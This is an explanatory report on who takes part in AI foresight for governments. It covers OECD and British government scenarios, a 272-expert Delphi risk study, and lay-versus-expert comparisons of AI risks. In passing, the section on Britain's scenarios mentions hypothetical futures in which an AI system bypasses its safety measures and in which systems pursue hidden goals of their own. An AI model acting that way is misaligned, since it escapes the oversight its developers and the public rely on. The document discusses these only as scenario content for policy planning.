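# Who takes part in the foresight behind international AI governance, and what difference it makes

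## How scenarios feed into international AI policy

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions, without trying to predict what will happen. Its most common product is the scenario, a description of one plausible future. Scenarios usually come in sets that differ in a few chosen uncertainties. Military planners, policy analysts and corporate strategists have used them since the 1950s, and they are now used in AI policy too.

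Officials have to decide which risks of AI deserve money, staff and treaty language before most of the harms have happened, so they rely on scenarios, expert surveys and scientific assessments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, built a meeting of its Global Strategy Group around AI scenarios in October 2024 and published further scenarios in 2026. The United Nations now has a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The people who write the material for such bodies influence what ministers worry about. Participatory foresight is meant to spread that influence by having people other than the commissioning body and its usual experts help produce the content.

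### Scenarios and forecasts

*Uit zicht*, a report by the scientific council that advises the Dutch government, describes forecasting as a sketch of a single, surprise-free future. The forecaster assumes that the mechanisms of the past will keep working, and usually allows for some uncertainty. The report uses "foresight" for exploring several possible futures. A forecast of clerical employment in 2035 would be a number with a range. A set of scenarios on the same subject might include one in which firms replace clerks quickly and another in which courts and unions slow the replacement, typically with no probability on either.

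*Participatory scenario planning* (Hamann, Hichert and Sitas, 2022) describes scenarios as deliberately divergent visions that help people explore uncertainty. They suit some decisions better than others. *Goal setting*, by the Dutch research organisation TNO, contrasts a government making policy for its own country with a company entering a new market. The government largely determines its own future, so it can picture an ideal and work back to the steps that lead there, which is called backcasting. The company has little influence over events, so it does better to ask which strategy would work in several situations. On AI, most governments are in the company's position, since the leading developers are in other countries.

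### How to build a set

Scenario work begins with a list of driving forces, which are factors that could shape the future, such as prices, laws, technologies and public attitudes. A European project on health inequalities, described in *Scenarios for population health inequalities in 2030 in Europe*, drew up its list through workshops and a web-based Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, seeing the group's answers and revising their own if they wish. The participants also wrote hypotheses about how each driver might evolve.

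The builders then sort the list. A force that matters but is fairly predictable, such as the ageing of a population, goes into every story. A force that matters a great deal and could go either way is a critical uncertainty. The builders normally keep only two of these, because each added uncertainty with two possible outcomes doubles the number of futures to discuss. Two uncertainties give four futures and five give thirty-two, which is too many for a meeting to discuss. Crossing the chosen two produces a grid with a different future in each corner.

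Each corner then needs a story that leads from the present to that future without contradicting itself. This is hard. *Foresight in public health*, written by the organisers of a European training course, reports that most participants struggled to understand the driving forces, and that many could not work out how the forces would interact.

The last step is to test policies against the scenarios. In the health project, a panel of local stakeholders in Lisbon appraised possible city policies against a best-case and a worst-case future. A policy that does well in every scenario is robust, while one that does well in only one depends on that scenario coming true. Without this step, the scenarios don't help anyone decide what to do.

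### The OECD's matrix of 2024

The set that the Global Strategy Group discussed was a two-by-two grid. The OECD took as its axes "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access", which it presented as the major strands of the global debate on AI policy. A system of global governance can give each of these more or less priority, and the four scenarios follow:

| | Inclusion and access achieved | Inclusion and access neglected |
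|---|---|---|
| **Safety and responsibility achieved** | Ideal: trustworthy, human-centred AI that benefits all | Suboptimal: safety at the expense of inclusion |
| **Safety and responsibility neglected** | Suboptimal: inclusion at the expense of safety | Worst case: neither |

These axes are unusual for the method. A critical uncertainty is normally something outside the planner's control, such as how fast a technology improves. The OECD's axes are two goals that governments might pursue or neglect, so the corners are already ranked, and the obvious lesson is to pursue both. The grid is good for getting officials to discuss trade-offs between the two goals, but poor for finding a policy that can withstand unexpected events, because it doesn't include them.

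The axes also determine which harms distinguish the scenarios from one another. An unsafe medical system counts as a failure on the first axis, and a country's inability to afford AI counts as a failure on the second. But a world in which a safe, cheap and universally available AI system puts a large part of a country's call-centre workers out of a job would sit near the ideal corner. So would a world in which two companies supply safe and accessible AI to everybody and dictate terms to governments.

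The OECD put labour, the environment, competition and the balance of global power on the agenda as two cross-cutting themes to discuss within each scenario. Because these themes applied to all four scenarios, they did not distinguish one from another. If the drafters had instead used two of these subjects as the axes, say the speed of job losses and the concentration of market power, safety and access would have become background themes, and the same officials would have spent a day and a half on a different set of dangers.

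This is true of scenarios in general, not just the OECD's. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computing papers that use the method, quotes an earlier scholar as saying that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when their makers aim for objectivity.

### From the choice of participants to official decisions

There are four steps between an idea about the future and a government decision: someone chooses the participants, someone tells them what the issue is, the participants produce something, and officials either use it or don't. The OECD's case shows all four.

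An expert group helped compile a list of 131 possible future benefits, risks and solutions. OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records the plan to turn the results of a survey on that list into scenarios. The OECD (2025) later described the scenarios that the group developed and discussed as a key input to the Global Strategy Group's meeting. The OECD had also consulted scientists, industry, other international organisations, and emerging and developing economies.

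According to the OECD (2024), the first part of the meeting included countries outside the organisation, a business body and a trade union body. The second part, on what the OECD should do about AI, was for member countries. Ordinary citizens do not appear on the list for either part.

Three tests help in judging such a process, and each bears on a different point in it.

**Representativeness** is how closely the participants match the population they are meant to stand for, in stated characteristics. The characteristics need to be stated because a panel can match a country by age and sex and still consist entirely of graduates. *Public participation in futuring* (Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen, 2024) reviewed 85 academic papers on foresight with members of the public, only 10 of which reported seeking a representative sample. Of the 85 papers, 59 described participants by occupation,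 five by income or affluence and one by social class.

**Expert dominance** occurs when experts or organisers determine the questions, information or conclusions of a process that is meant to include other voices. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, read all eight foresight documents that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024. They rarely mentioned human-like or superintelligent AI, and only in introductions, where it added urgency. The main content dealt with specific uses of AI in health care and their practical problems, such as poor data and bias. Tucker concludes that the organisation's framing and its use of experts steered the findings towards policies it already held. The documents alone cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that health experts would have focused on narrow medical uses without any steering. Either way, the reports contain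 very little about the larger dangers that other bodies put first.

**Uptake** is a traceable effect on an official text, decision, budget or debate, so being read is not enough. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a report by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), cites a Dutch survey in which more than 90 per cent of respondents in government departments and related research institutes used scenarios.

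The Dutch council's *Uit zicht* describes how a set of scenarios shrinks once a decision is due. Officials declare one scenario the most likely or the most desirable and forget the rest, or they average the set into a single picture. People the council interviewed explained that a single image or number gives political negotiators something to agree on.

The OECD states that the discussions at its own meeting helped to shape its strategic direction on AI. Outsiders will find this hard to check because the participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

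### Why widen participation

Barendregt and her co-authors use the science policy scholar Andy Stirling's distinction between three grounds for participation. Participation can improve the result (the substantive ground), make the result easier to carry out or accept (instrumental), and be something people are owed (normative).

The substantive argument for wider participation is that a broader group notices risks that specialists miss. *Governing antimicrobial resistance in Norwegian livestock farming to 2050* describes a project that tried to broaden its group and failed. The researchers invited people from civil society, public health and environmental health, who could not attend. Interviews filled some of the gap, but the researchers judged that the final vision mainly reflected the priorities of the agricultural organisations that did come. This is a considered impression, since they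 had no second workshop to compare it with, but it is believable because they had no motive to criticise their own results.

The normative case for participation is that people who will live with the consequences of a decision have a claim to be heard on it, whether or not they improve it. Organisers seldom choose participants for this reason. Among the 85 papers, Barendregt and colleagues found 15 in which organisers chose people for their relevant non-expert knowledge and two in which they cited a right to be involved.

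Being heard also did not give participants much power. On a well-known scale of citizen participation, 16 processes ranked at levels where the public shared or held power, and 44 at levels where it could speak but had no assurance that those in power would act. The other 25 did not fit the scale. In one early workshop on urban living, residents, business people and policymakers contributed ideas as equals, but they had no clear way to take the ideas forward themselves, so everything then depended on the local council.

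A more radical argument concerns the images of the future that people already hold when they take part in foresight. In *Colonising the future*, Sardar (1993) argued that futures studies was becoming a tool for colonising "the non-Western future itself". In his account, the process begins with bibliographies, which make some authors more visible than others. Textbook writers cite the visible authors, students learn to see them as the authorities, and these authorities then work as consultants, writing national plans.

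Sardar gives concrete evidence for the early links. One introductory textbook listed 119 items in its annotated bibliography, none by a non-Western writer. A study of "what futurists believe" started from a list of 125 names, took advice from business subscribers and ended with 17 white men, whose average age was 58. Its compilers explained that non-Western futurists were less well known to American ones. Sardar's evidence for the last link is weaker. He asserts, without showing it, that an American government report set the priorities of Malaysia's, China's and Mexico's long-range plans.

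He argued that even the futurists who borrowed from other cultures used Indian or Buddhist ideas to repair a Western picture of the future. On that view, including people from more countries changes little if everyone in the room works with the same imported images. *The future as a public good* surveys later decolonial writers, who speak of "stolen futures", paths that colonised peoples never got to take.

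The narrower complaint about who takes part still holds. Three decades after Sardar, the vast majority of the 85 processes in Barendregt's review were in the Global North. The review covered only English-language journals, so it probably exaggerates the imbalance. But the UN Futures Lab and International Science Council's *Futures Thinking and Strategic Foresight in Action* (2025) also acknowledges that Northern examples have historically dominated the discussion.

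### What "Global South" covers

The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, many of which negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77 and China. Membership does not depend on latitude. When the UN Futures Lab and International Science Council included a New Zealand project in their collection for its indigenous approach to the future, they noted that New Zealand is not part of the Global South.

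China is hard to classify as part of the global North or South. Its government calls it a developing country and a member of the Global South, and it usually votes and negotiates with the Group of 77, though the name "Group of 77 and China" lists it separately. But it also has the world's second-largest economy, a permanent seat on the Security Council and AI companies that compete with the American leaders. India, which also claims to speak for the South, has left China out of the Voice of Global South summits it has hosted since 2023. The classification affects any count of who takes part. A committee with several Chinese members looks balanced between North and South if China counts as part of the South, and tilted away from poorer countries if it doesn't.

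### The case against

Van der Helm (2007), in *Ten insolvable dilemmas of participation*, accepts that foresight needs participation but argues that participation adds new problems without solving the existing ones. He calls the new problems dilemmas because no standard design removes them.

*Researching the future*, by researchers who ran scenario work on human genome editing, points out that being able to give several days to such an exercise is a privilege. A shorter event lets more kinds of people come, but gives them less time to question their briefing, so they depend more on whoever wrote it. Making the group more representative in this way therefore also increases expert dominance. Payment and childcare reduce the problem but don't remove it.

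*The reflective futures practitioner* (2014), a study of two projects at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, found that involving stakeholders can broaden the range of issues but can also compromise the relevance, credibility and legitimacy of the result.

Some also suspect that lay people have little to add on technical questions. This suspicion rests on a traditional view of expertise that has lost ground, as Pellizzoni's *Uncertainty and Participatory Democracy* shows. On that view, experts supply objective facts, their disagreements are temporary, and their values either play no part or are uncontroversial. If that were right, a lay panel (people chosen because they are neither specialists in the subject nor officials responsible for it) could contribute nothing useful.

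*Forward-looking activities*, an assessment of a European method for collecting citizens' visions, argues in reply to the sceptics that expert forecasts in business, sport and crime have sometimes been no more accurate than those of non-experts, and that expert studies of the same question can reach opposite results. But experts' poor forecasts in sport do not suggest that a random group of citizens can tell whether an AI model is able to help someone make a pathogen, and on that kind of question the sceptics are right.

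Much of what goes into a scenario, though, is a value judgement. Whether job losses belong on an axis or among the background themes depends on how much they matter compared with accidents or unequal access, and to whom. Engineers have no special training for that judgement, and a call-centre worker may have thought about it much more.

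## Who writes the AI scenarios and risk rankings that governments use

The people who produce AI scenarios and risk rankings for governments are mostly computer scientists, policy specialists and officials, and most work in North America or Europe. Three recent projects published enough about their methods to show who took part and what they produced: the OECD's scenarios of February 2026, two generations of British government scenarios, and a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks.

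### The OECD's four speeds

The grid that the OECD put before its Global Strategy Group in 2024 varied safety and inclusion. Its 2026 set varies the speed at which the most advanced AI systems improve. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four classes of future:

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with a lot of human help |
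| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people checking the important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, within limits that people set |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, in pursuit of broad goals that the systems can revise |

Each row is based on a profile of nine abilities, such as language, social interaction and robotic intelligence, each scored from one to five. There are also eight variants, including "superintelligence", in which seven of the nine scores are above the top of the scale. The authors attach no probabilities, and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own forecasts, though these fell mostly in the second and third rows.

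The evidence stops at October 2025 and quickly became outdated. In the first scenario, AI stays at roughly that month's level, which newer models have already passed.

Speed of progress is a better axis than the two goals of 2024 by the usual rules of scenario building, because most governments can do little to change that speed. Choosing it also determined whom the OECD needed to ask. The OECD interviewed nine technical experts, chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. Three work in the United Kingdom (at Southampton, Loughborough and the government's AI Security Institute), and one each in Canada, Chile, Ireland, Japan, Sweden and the United States. All seven countries belong to the OECD. Only Álvaro Soto, of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, works in the Global South, and none of the nine works in Africa, China or India.

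Other people commented on the work. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine government delegations, including those of Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, whose 2023 survey on future benefits and risks was used for the 2024 grid, reviewed the draft, and the authors refined the scenarios in response. They describe the review in two sentences and give no example of a change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the wider group added anything that the nine had missed.

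The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of scientists, also uses the four scenarios, but that group did not arrive at them independently of Hobbs and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, was one of their nine interviewees, and they thank five members of the report's writing team for their input.

### What a single axis leaves out

Two countries could have equally capable AI and very different lives. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, has published futures that show this. The five futures in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) differ on six uncertainties, each with a score from one to five, and four of them form two pairs with the same capability:

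| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, most firms use it to produce more, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment holds steady. In Transformation Economy, firms use it to replace their staff, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes abroad. Both scenarios would fall under "progress continues" on the OECD's axis, though a finance ministry or a trade union would see them as different futures.

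The axis also doesn't show who can use the technology. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI's performance on reasoning tasks drops substantially in "low-resource" languages, those with little digital text to train on. But their scenarios track the best performance of the best systems. Progress could continue for people who work in English while speakers of Amharic get something closer to the second row of the OECD's table. The OECD asked its interviewees eight questions, all about what AI will be able to do, when, and with how much human help, and none about languages, countries, or who would gain and lose.

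Computer scientists are the right people to ask about the pace of computer science, and the authors offer the scenarios as a baseline. The problem arises when a government treats that baseline as a full set of AI futures and skips the other questions, on which a wider group would have the most to say.

### Britain's first set

GO-Science built its first AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is based on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Two outcomes for each uncertainty give 32 possible futures, so scenario writers usually drop three of the uncertainties.

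GO-Science kept all five uncertainties and reduced the number of futures instead. Its team tested each extreme against every other and discarded combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. This method lets a set of scenarios reflect more than two uncertainties, but it gives a lot of power to the people who judge which combinations are coherent.

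The scores show one effect of those judgements. In the 2023 set, the two scenarios with the most open access to AI score 1 and 2 out of 5 for safety, while the three with the most restricted access score 5, 4 and 4. The experts had reasoned, plausibly, that open systems are easier to misuse. But a department that used the set to test a policy on open models would have seen only futures in which openness went badly. Restricted access also looks safer in the scores than in the scenario descriptions. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", which scores 4 for safety, one system may have become capable enough to bypass its safety measures. GO-Science lowered the score in 2026. That scenario's successor, Take-Off, in which the United States controls access to systems with hidden goals of their own, scores 1 for security.

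More than 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed to the 2023 work. The acknowledgements name 29 people from outside the British government. Six worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and one split his time between New York University and the AI company Anthropic. All except a foresight analyst at the OECD worked at British or American institutions or companies. About twenty public bodies also took part, from the intelligence agency GCHQ to the Food Standards Agency. The Department for Work and Pensions is not listed, although one of the five scenarios is about mass job losses.

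Dexter Docherty, the foresight analyst, went on to co-write the OECD's 2026 scenarios. Nick Jennings of Loughborough University advised on the British scenarios and was later one of the OECD's nine interviewees. The AI Security Institute, which employs another of the nine, worked with GO-Science on the 2026 update. Such overlap is normal in a small field and probably makes the work better informed, but it also makes a blind spot in one document likely to turn up in the next.

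### Thirty-two members of the public

GO-Science asked 32 members of the public for their views in 2023. The research company Thinks recruited them in three locations, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each attended two workshops, the first in person and the second online. GO-Science says the project was smaller and faster than it would have liked, and that the participants were not as well informed as they would have been after a full deliberative exercise.

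In the first workshop, participants ranked four factors: safety, capability, use and constraints. They then discussed summaries of the five finished scenarios and said what they found plausible, good or worrying. In the second workshop, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of the first and discussed who should act.

The group cared more about safety than about what AI could do. They expected job losses and thought older people would find it hardest to retrain. They also worried about fraud, about the gains going to business owners, and about people losing skills and social contact. One participant pointed out that call centres were already closing. The group wanted the government to regulate companies and use profits from AI to pay for retraining.

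The participants' favourite scenario was "AI Disappoints", in which the technology improves slowly and investors lose interest. Officials who hoped that AI would raise Britain's weak productivity growth saw this as a problem to plan for. The participants mostly found it a relief, and one said that "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

GO-Science acknowledges that the design of the exercise probably made risks more prominent. It had left new government policy out of the scenarios, so that departments could test their own ideas against them, and had deliberately included no benign future. People who look at five troubled worlds without new regulation will tend to ask for regulation. But GO-Science also reports that participants voiced more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the design cannot account for all of their worry. It does account for some of what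 they didn't discuss, because geopolitics, one of the five uncertainties, was missing from the factors they ranked, and the exercise did not ask them which uncertainties they would have chosen.

There is no sign that the workshops changed the scenarios, which experts had made and departments used to test their policies. GO-Science wanted to learn how people perceived the futures, which elements they felt strongly about and what might lead to a better one, but it did not aim to revise the scenarios. When it described the 2023 method three years later, it listed four stages, from identifying the uncertainties to writing the stories, and mentioned the public in none of them. The published report did include the participants' views, in a separate chapter and in two of the key findings.

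### The 2026 update

In June 2026 GO-Science replaced all its scenarios. The lowest capability score now describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so the range no longer includes a plateau. "AI Disappoints", the scenario the 32 participants liked best, became "Slow Burn" because GO-Science thought it unlikely that AI would conclusively disappoint. The new version is less reassuring, because in it AI writes nearly all software and displaces some junior workers.

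In the 2023 report, GO-Science and its experts called for large-scale public dialogue, which could build on the small study. The update doesn't list any such dialogue. GO-Science says it used desk research, expert workshops and peer review, with experts from government, academia and industry. It took public opinion from published surveys, such as the government's own tracker of attitudes to data and AI.

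One change does match what the public had said. Mass unemployment was a leading worry for the participants, and labour displacement, which was part of the uncertainty about use in 2023, is now a sixth uncertainty with its own score. But GO-Science attributes its adjustments to feedback from peer reviewers, and says it made this one because how widely firms use AI and what AI does to jobs are separate questions. The participants may have helped to put the subject in officials' minds, but nobody recorded such an influence, so the change doesn't meet the test for uptake.

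The authors also concede that none of the six uncertainties focuses directly on social effects such as loneliness, job quality and inequality, and suggest that policymakers develop these points themselves. The participants had raised lost social contact and inequality in 2023.

### A panel of 272 experts

Scenarios leave readers to decide which danger matters most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put that question to 272 experts in 37 countries, using a Delphi study. The core team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some were invited or recommended by colleagues, while others volunteered through a public form, which may have attracted people more worried about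 AI.

The first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and reasons. Revision rounds followed in October and November, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three.

The 24 risks came from a catalogue that researchers had built out of 74 earlier lists. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030. Suppose that an expert puts 5 points on negligible, 10 on minor, 35 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe is then 20 per cent, and the average severity is

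$$0.05\times1+0.10\times2+0.35\times3+0.30\times4+0.20\times5=3.5.$$

The experts did this twice, once on the assumption that governments and firms carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity in the first case:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions | Experts in that field |
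|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | under 10% | 71 |

The order within the table means little, because the severity scores are almost identical and the margins of error on the probabilities overlap. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and even with precautions it put the chance at 5 per cent or more for every risk.

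These numbers seem so high partly because an event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give higher odds to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for far deadlier events. A ministry would be unwise to base its budget on the 21.5 per cent figure. Comparing the estimates for different risks is more useful, provided that the panel's make-up did not bias the comparison.

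### Two panellists from Africa

Of the 272 experts, 211 gave their region. A region's representation ratio is its share of the panel divided by its share of the world's population, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match.

| Region | Panellists | Share of panel | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 15 | 7.1% | 0.57% | 12.5 |
| North America | 91 | 43.1% | 4.7% | 9.2 |
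| Europe | 76 | 36.0% | 9.0% | 4.0 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 23 | 10.9% | 58.7% | 0.2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1.4% | 8.1% | 0.2 |
| Africa | 2 | 0.9% | 18.8% | 0.05 |

One more panellist chose "other". The population shares follow United Nations estimates for 2025, which count Mexico in Latin America. The study lists the Middle East separately but the UN does not, so the table includes it in Asia. Small differences in regional borders would not change the overall pattern. Relative to population, North America had about 180 times as many panellists as Africa. A panel proportional to population would have had about 40 Africans.

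Comparing a panel of specialists with world population is a strict test, since specialists in AI risk cluster around the universities and companies that build AI. Comparing it with the number of qualified people in each region would probably give less extreme ratios. But the panel was rating harm to the world, and it judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to almost every risk, so it is fair to compare where the panellists live with where the public lives.

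Analysts usually correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. For Africa to count for 18.8 per cent of the result, each of the two African panellists would need 9.4 per cent of the total weight, while each of the 91 North Americans would have about 0.05 per cent.

Suppose one of the two panellists put the chance of some catastrophe at 40 per cent, and a colleague who could just as easily have joined the panel would have said 10 per cent. Replacing the first with the second would lower the global figure by nearly three points, enough to take a risk from 12 per cent to below the study's 10 per cent comparison line.

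Statisticians express the damage as an effective sample size. If opinions vary about as much within one region as within another, a weighted panel is only as informative as an unweighted one with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_r s_r^2/n_r}$$

members, where $s_r$ is a region's share of world population and $n_r$ the number of panellists from it. For the 210 people in the table this comes to about 29. Most of the loss comes from Africa and Asia, where a few people would have to stand for more than three-quarters of humanity.

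The problem is worse than this because the experts rated only the risks in their own field. Only 34 rated environmental harm. If Africans were as likely as the other experts to be in that group, the expected number of Africans in it would be one-third. Weighting can only increase the influence of answers that were given, so it cannot help if no African rated a risk. Saeri and colleagues propose re-weighted sampling for future studies, which would help only if it meant recruiting many more people from regions with few participants before the first round.

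### Whether a Northern panel neglects Southern concerns

This panel gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe even with precautions in place. Three are in the table of leading risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and centralisation of power. The other two were environmental harm, at 12 per cent, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 per cent. The panel rated these two risks this highly even though 79 per cent of its members were in North America and Europe, a makeup that might be expected to favour rogue AI over poverty and pollution.

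The experts' comments suggest why. They expected the energy demands of large models to persist and automation to add to existing economic inequalities. Competitive dynamics, by contrast, fell from 16.6 to 7 per cent. These results do not fit a simple account in which Northern experts neglect the harms that fall on poorer people.

There are reasons to be cautious about these ratings. The 34 people who rated environmental harm had named it as one of their fields, and people often work on what worries them. When the whole panel picked its three greatest concerns from the full list, neither environmental harm nor inequality and unemployment made the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, and centralisation of power came second, with 23.5 per cent. The definition of centralisation of power includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the panel had not overlooked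 who gains from AI.

Geography may matter more at an earlier stage, when someone chooses the categories. The study also covered which parts of the economy were most vulnerable, using 14 sectors based on the North American Industry Classification System. Its definition of national security mentions the National Guard and the Marine Corps. Farming is in the same category as mining, construction and manufacturing, which the experts rated as one of the less vulnerable because its firms use less AI. In a country where most people make their living from farming, a panel would probably want to split that category before rating it.

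## Whether lay people and experts put the same AI risks first

Including lay people on a panel could change its results in three ways. They might name a risk that the experts had left out, rank the same risks differently, or hold somebody else responsible for dealing with them. A government can respond to a different ranking by moving money and staff, but an omitted risk calls for research, and a dispute about responsibility calls for a political decision.

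Since 2023, researchers have looked for differences between lay people's and experts' views of AI risks, mostly those of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They have found that the two groups rank risks differently and disagree about who should act, but they have found few risks that experts had overlooked altogether. There are a fair number of studies, but the evidence is limited because hardly any of them gave lay people and experts the same task.

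### Risks that experts had left out

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked EU residents in the summer of 2023 to write a short story about generative AI harming the news, set five years ahead in the country where they lived. Of the 156 stories, the researchers dropped 37 that were off topic or showed signs of machine writing. The other 119 came from 35 news consumers, 41 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 IT workers.

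All three groups wrote about job losses, fake news and a more polarised public. Consumers wrote more than the others about addiction and mental distress, and hacking came up mainly in the technologists' stories. Content creators gave the most detail on the quality of journalism, and only they worried that readers would no longer be able to tell articles from advertisements.

Kieslich and colleagues had no expert panel to compare with these groups, so they used published expert lists of the harms of language models and image generators. Those lists included little about the economic pressure and moral choices that people in the news business face. In one story, a writer must choose between a possibly unreliable AI system and research that would take him much longer. None of the 119 stories mentioned the environmental impact of AI, which expert lists often include. This may be because the instructions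 pointed the writers towards the news.

The instructions also make the differences between the groups hard to interpret. The researchers told consumers to make their main character a news consumer, creators a content creator, and technologists a developer, because people in a pilot had struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves. But a story about a news consumer will tend to be about what happens to news consumers, whoever writes it. Researchers would need to assign characters at random to separate what writers know from what a character's job brings to mind.

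*Particip-AI* (2024), by Mun and colleagues, gave its 295 participants more freedom. They proposed their own uses for AI, then considered what could go wrong if each system was built and if it wasn't. They named harms such as distrust of AI and of institutions, which Mun and colleagues saw as an addition to expert lists. The harms of not building a system also strongly influenced whether participants thought it should be built. Catalogues of AI risks usually leave out that kind of harm, though it may matter a lot to someone who lives hours from a doctor.

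Poorer communities might add the most, since they seldom appear in expert panels. For *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (2026), Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues ran three full-day workshops in Ocean View, Cape Town, with Art Vibrations, a local youth organisation for the performing arts, between October 2024 and February 2025. Ocean View is a township where the apartheid government resettled people it had forced from their homes.

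The older participants feared that AI might stop young people in Ocean View from coming to them for advice, a fear that did not appear in the European stories. "If it becomes smarter, we will become valueless," said a woman of 45. Others talked about cost, and one asked whether to spend 50 rand, about three dollars, on "the robot" or on bread. A participant in the education group thought a learning app would be pointless unless it spoke Afrikaaps, the local variety of Afrikaans.

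The 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues put to their expert panel include unequal performance across groups and the devaluation of human effort, and the complaints from Ocean View fit under those headings or under inequality. The workshops added detail about who loses and how. An official who reads "devaluation of human effort" will probably think of illustrators and translators, not of a grandmother whose grandchildren have stopped asking her things.

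The workshops were not designed to find risks, though. The second and third asked participants to imagine AI systems that would help them or their community, so they mostly produced useful inventions. One group in the second workshop designed a smart home with a fingerprint lock, and one in the third a guide to local services that would work offline and generate CVs. Attendance also fell from 24 to 18 and then to 12. Nobody ran the same workshops in a rich suburb, so we can't be sure how much poverty shaped the answers, but the remarks about bread make it fairly safe to judge that it did.

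### The same risks in a different order

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, made the most direct comparison in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and to 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through AI conferences.

The public and the experts had similar levels of concern about some risks. Sixty-six per cent of the public and 70 per cent of the experts were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 per cent of each group were that concerned about biased decisions. They differed widely on jobs, with 56 per cent of the public that concerned, against 25 per cent of the experts. The public was also much less optimistic overall, with 17 per cent expecting AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, against 56 per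 cent of the experts.

The experts may know something about how slowly firms adopt new tools. They also have skills that AI makes more valuable, so they have less reason to fear for their own jobs. Pew's figures cannot show which of these explains the gap, but they show that it is large on one subject and almost absent on others. The 32 members of the British public whom GO-Science consulted in 2023 also worried about jobs.

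Comparisons between regions are harder to interpret. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos poll covering 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But countries that are equally excited or nervous could still worry about different risks. Ipsos also recruits online, and in many middle-income countries its samples are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population.

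For *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags (2025) worked with local partners to hold dialogues with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. Each group discussed one technology, either generative AI or facial processing, which includes facial recognition. The organisers balanced the groups by gender, age and knowledge of AI.

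The Indian and German participants were more critical of facial processing than the Bolivian, Nigerian and Japanese ones. Each group includes a rich country and at least one poorer one, so the split doesn't follow a North-South divide. National experience with police cameras or identity schemes might explain it better, but the researchers did not test that.

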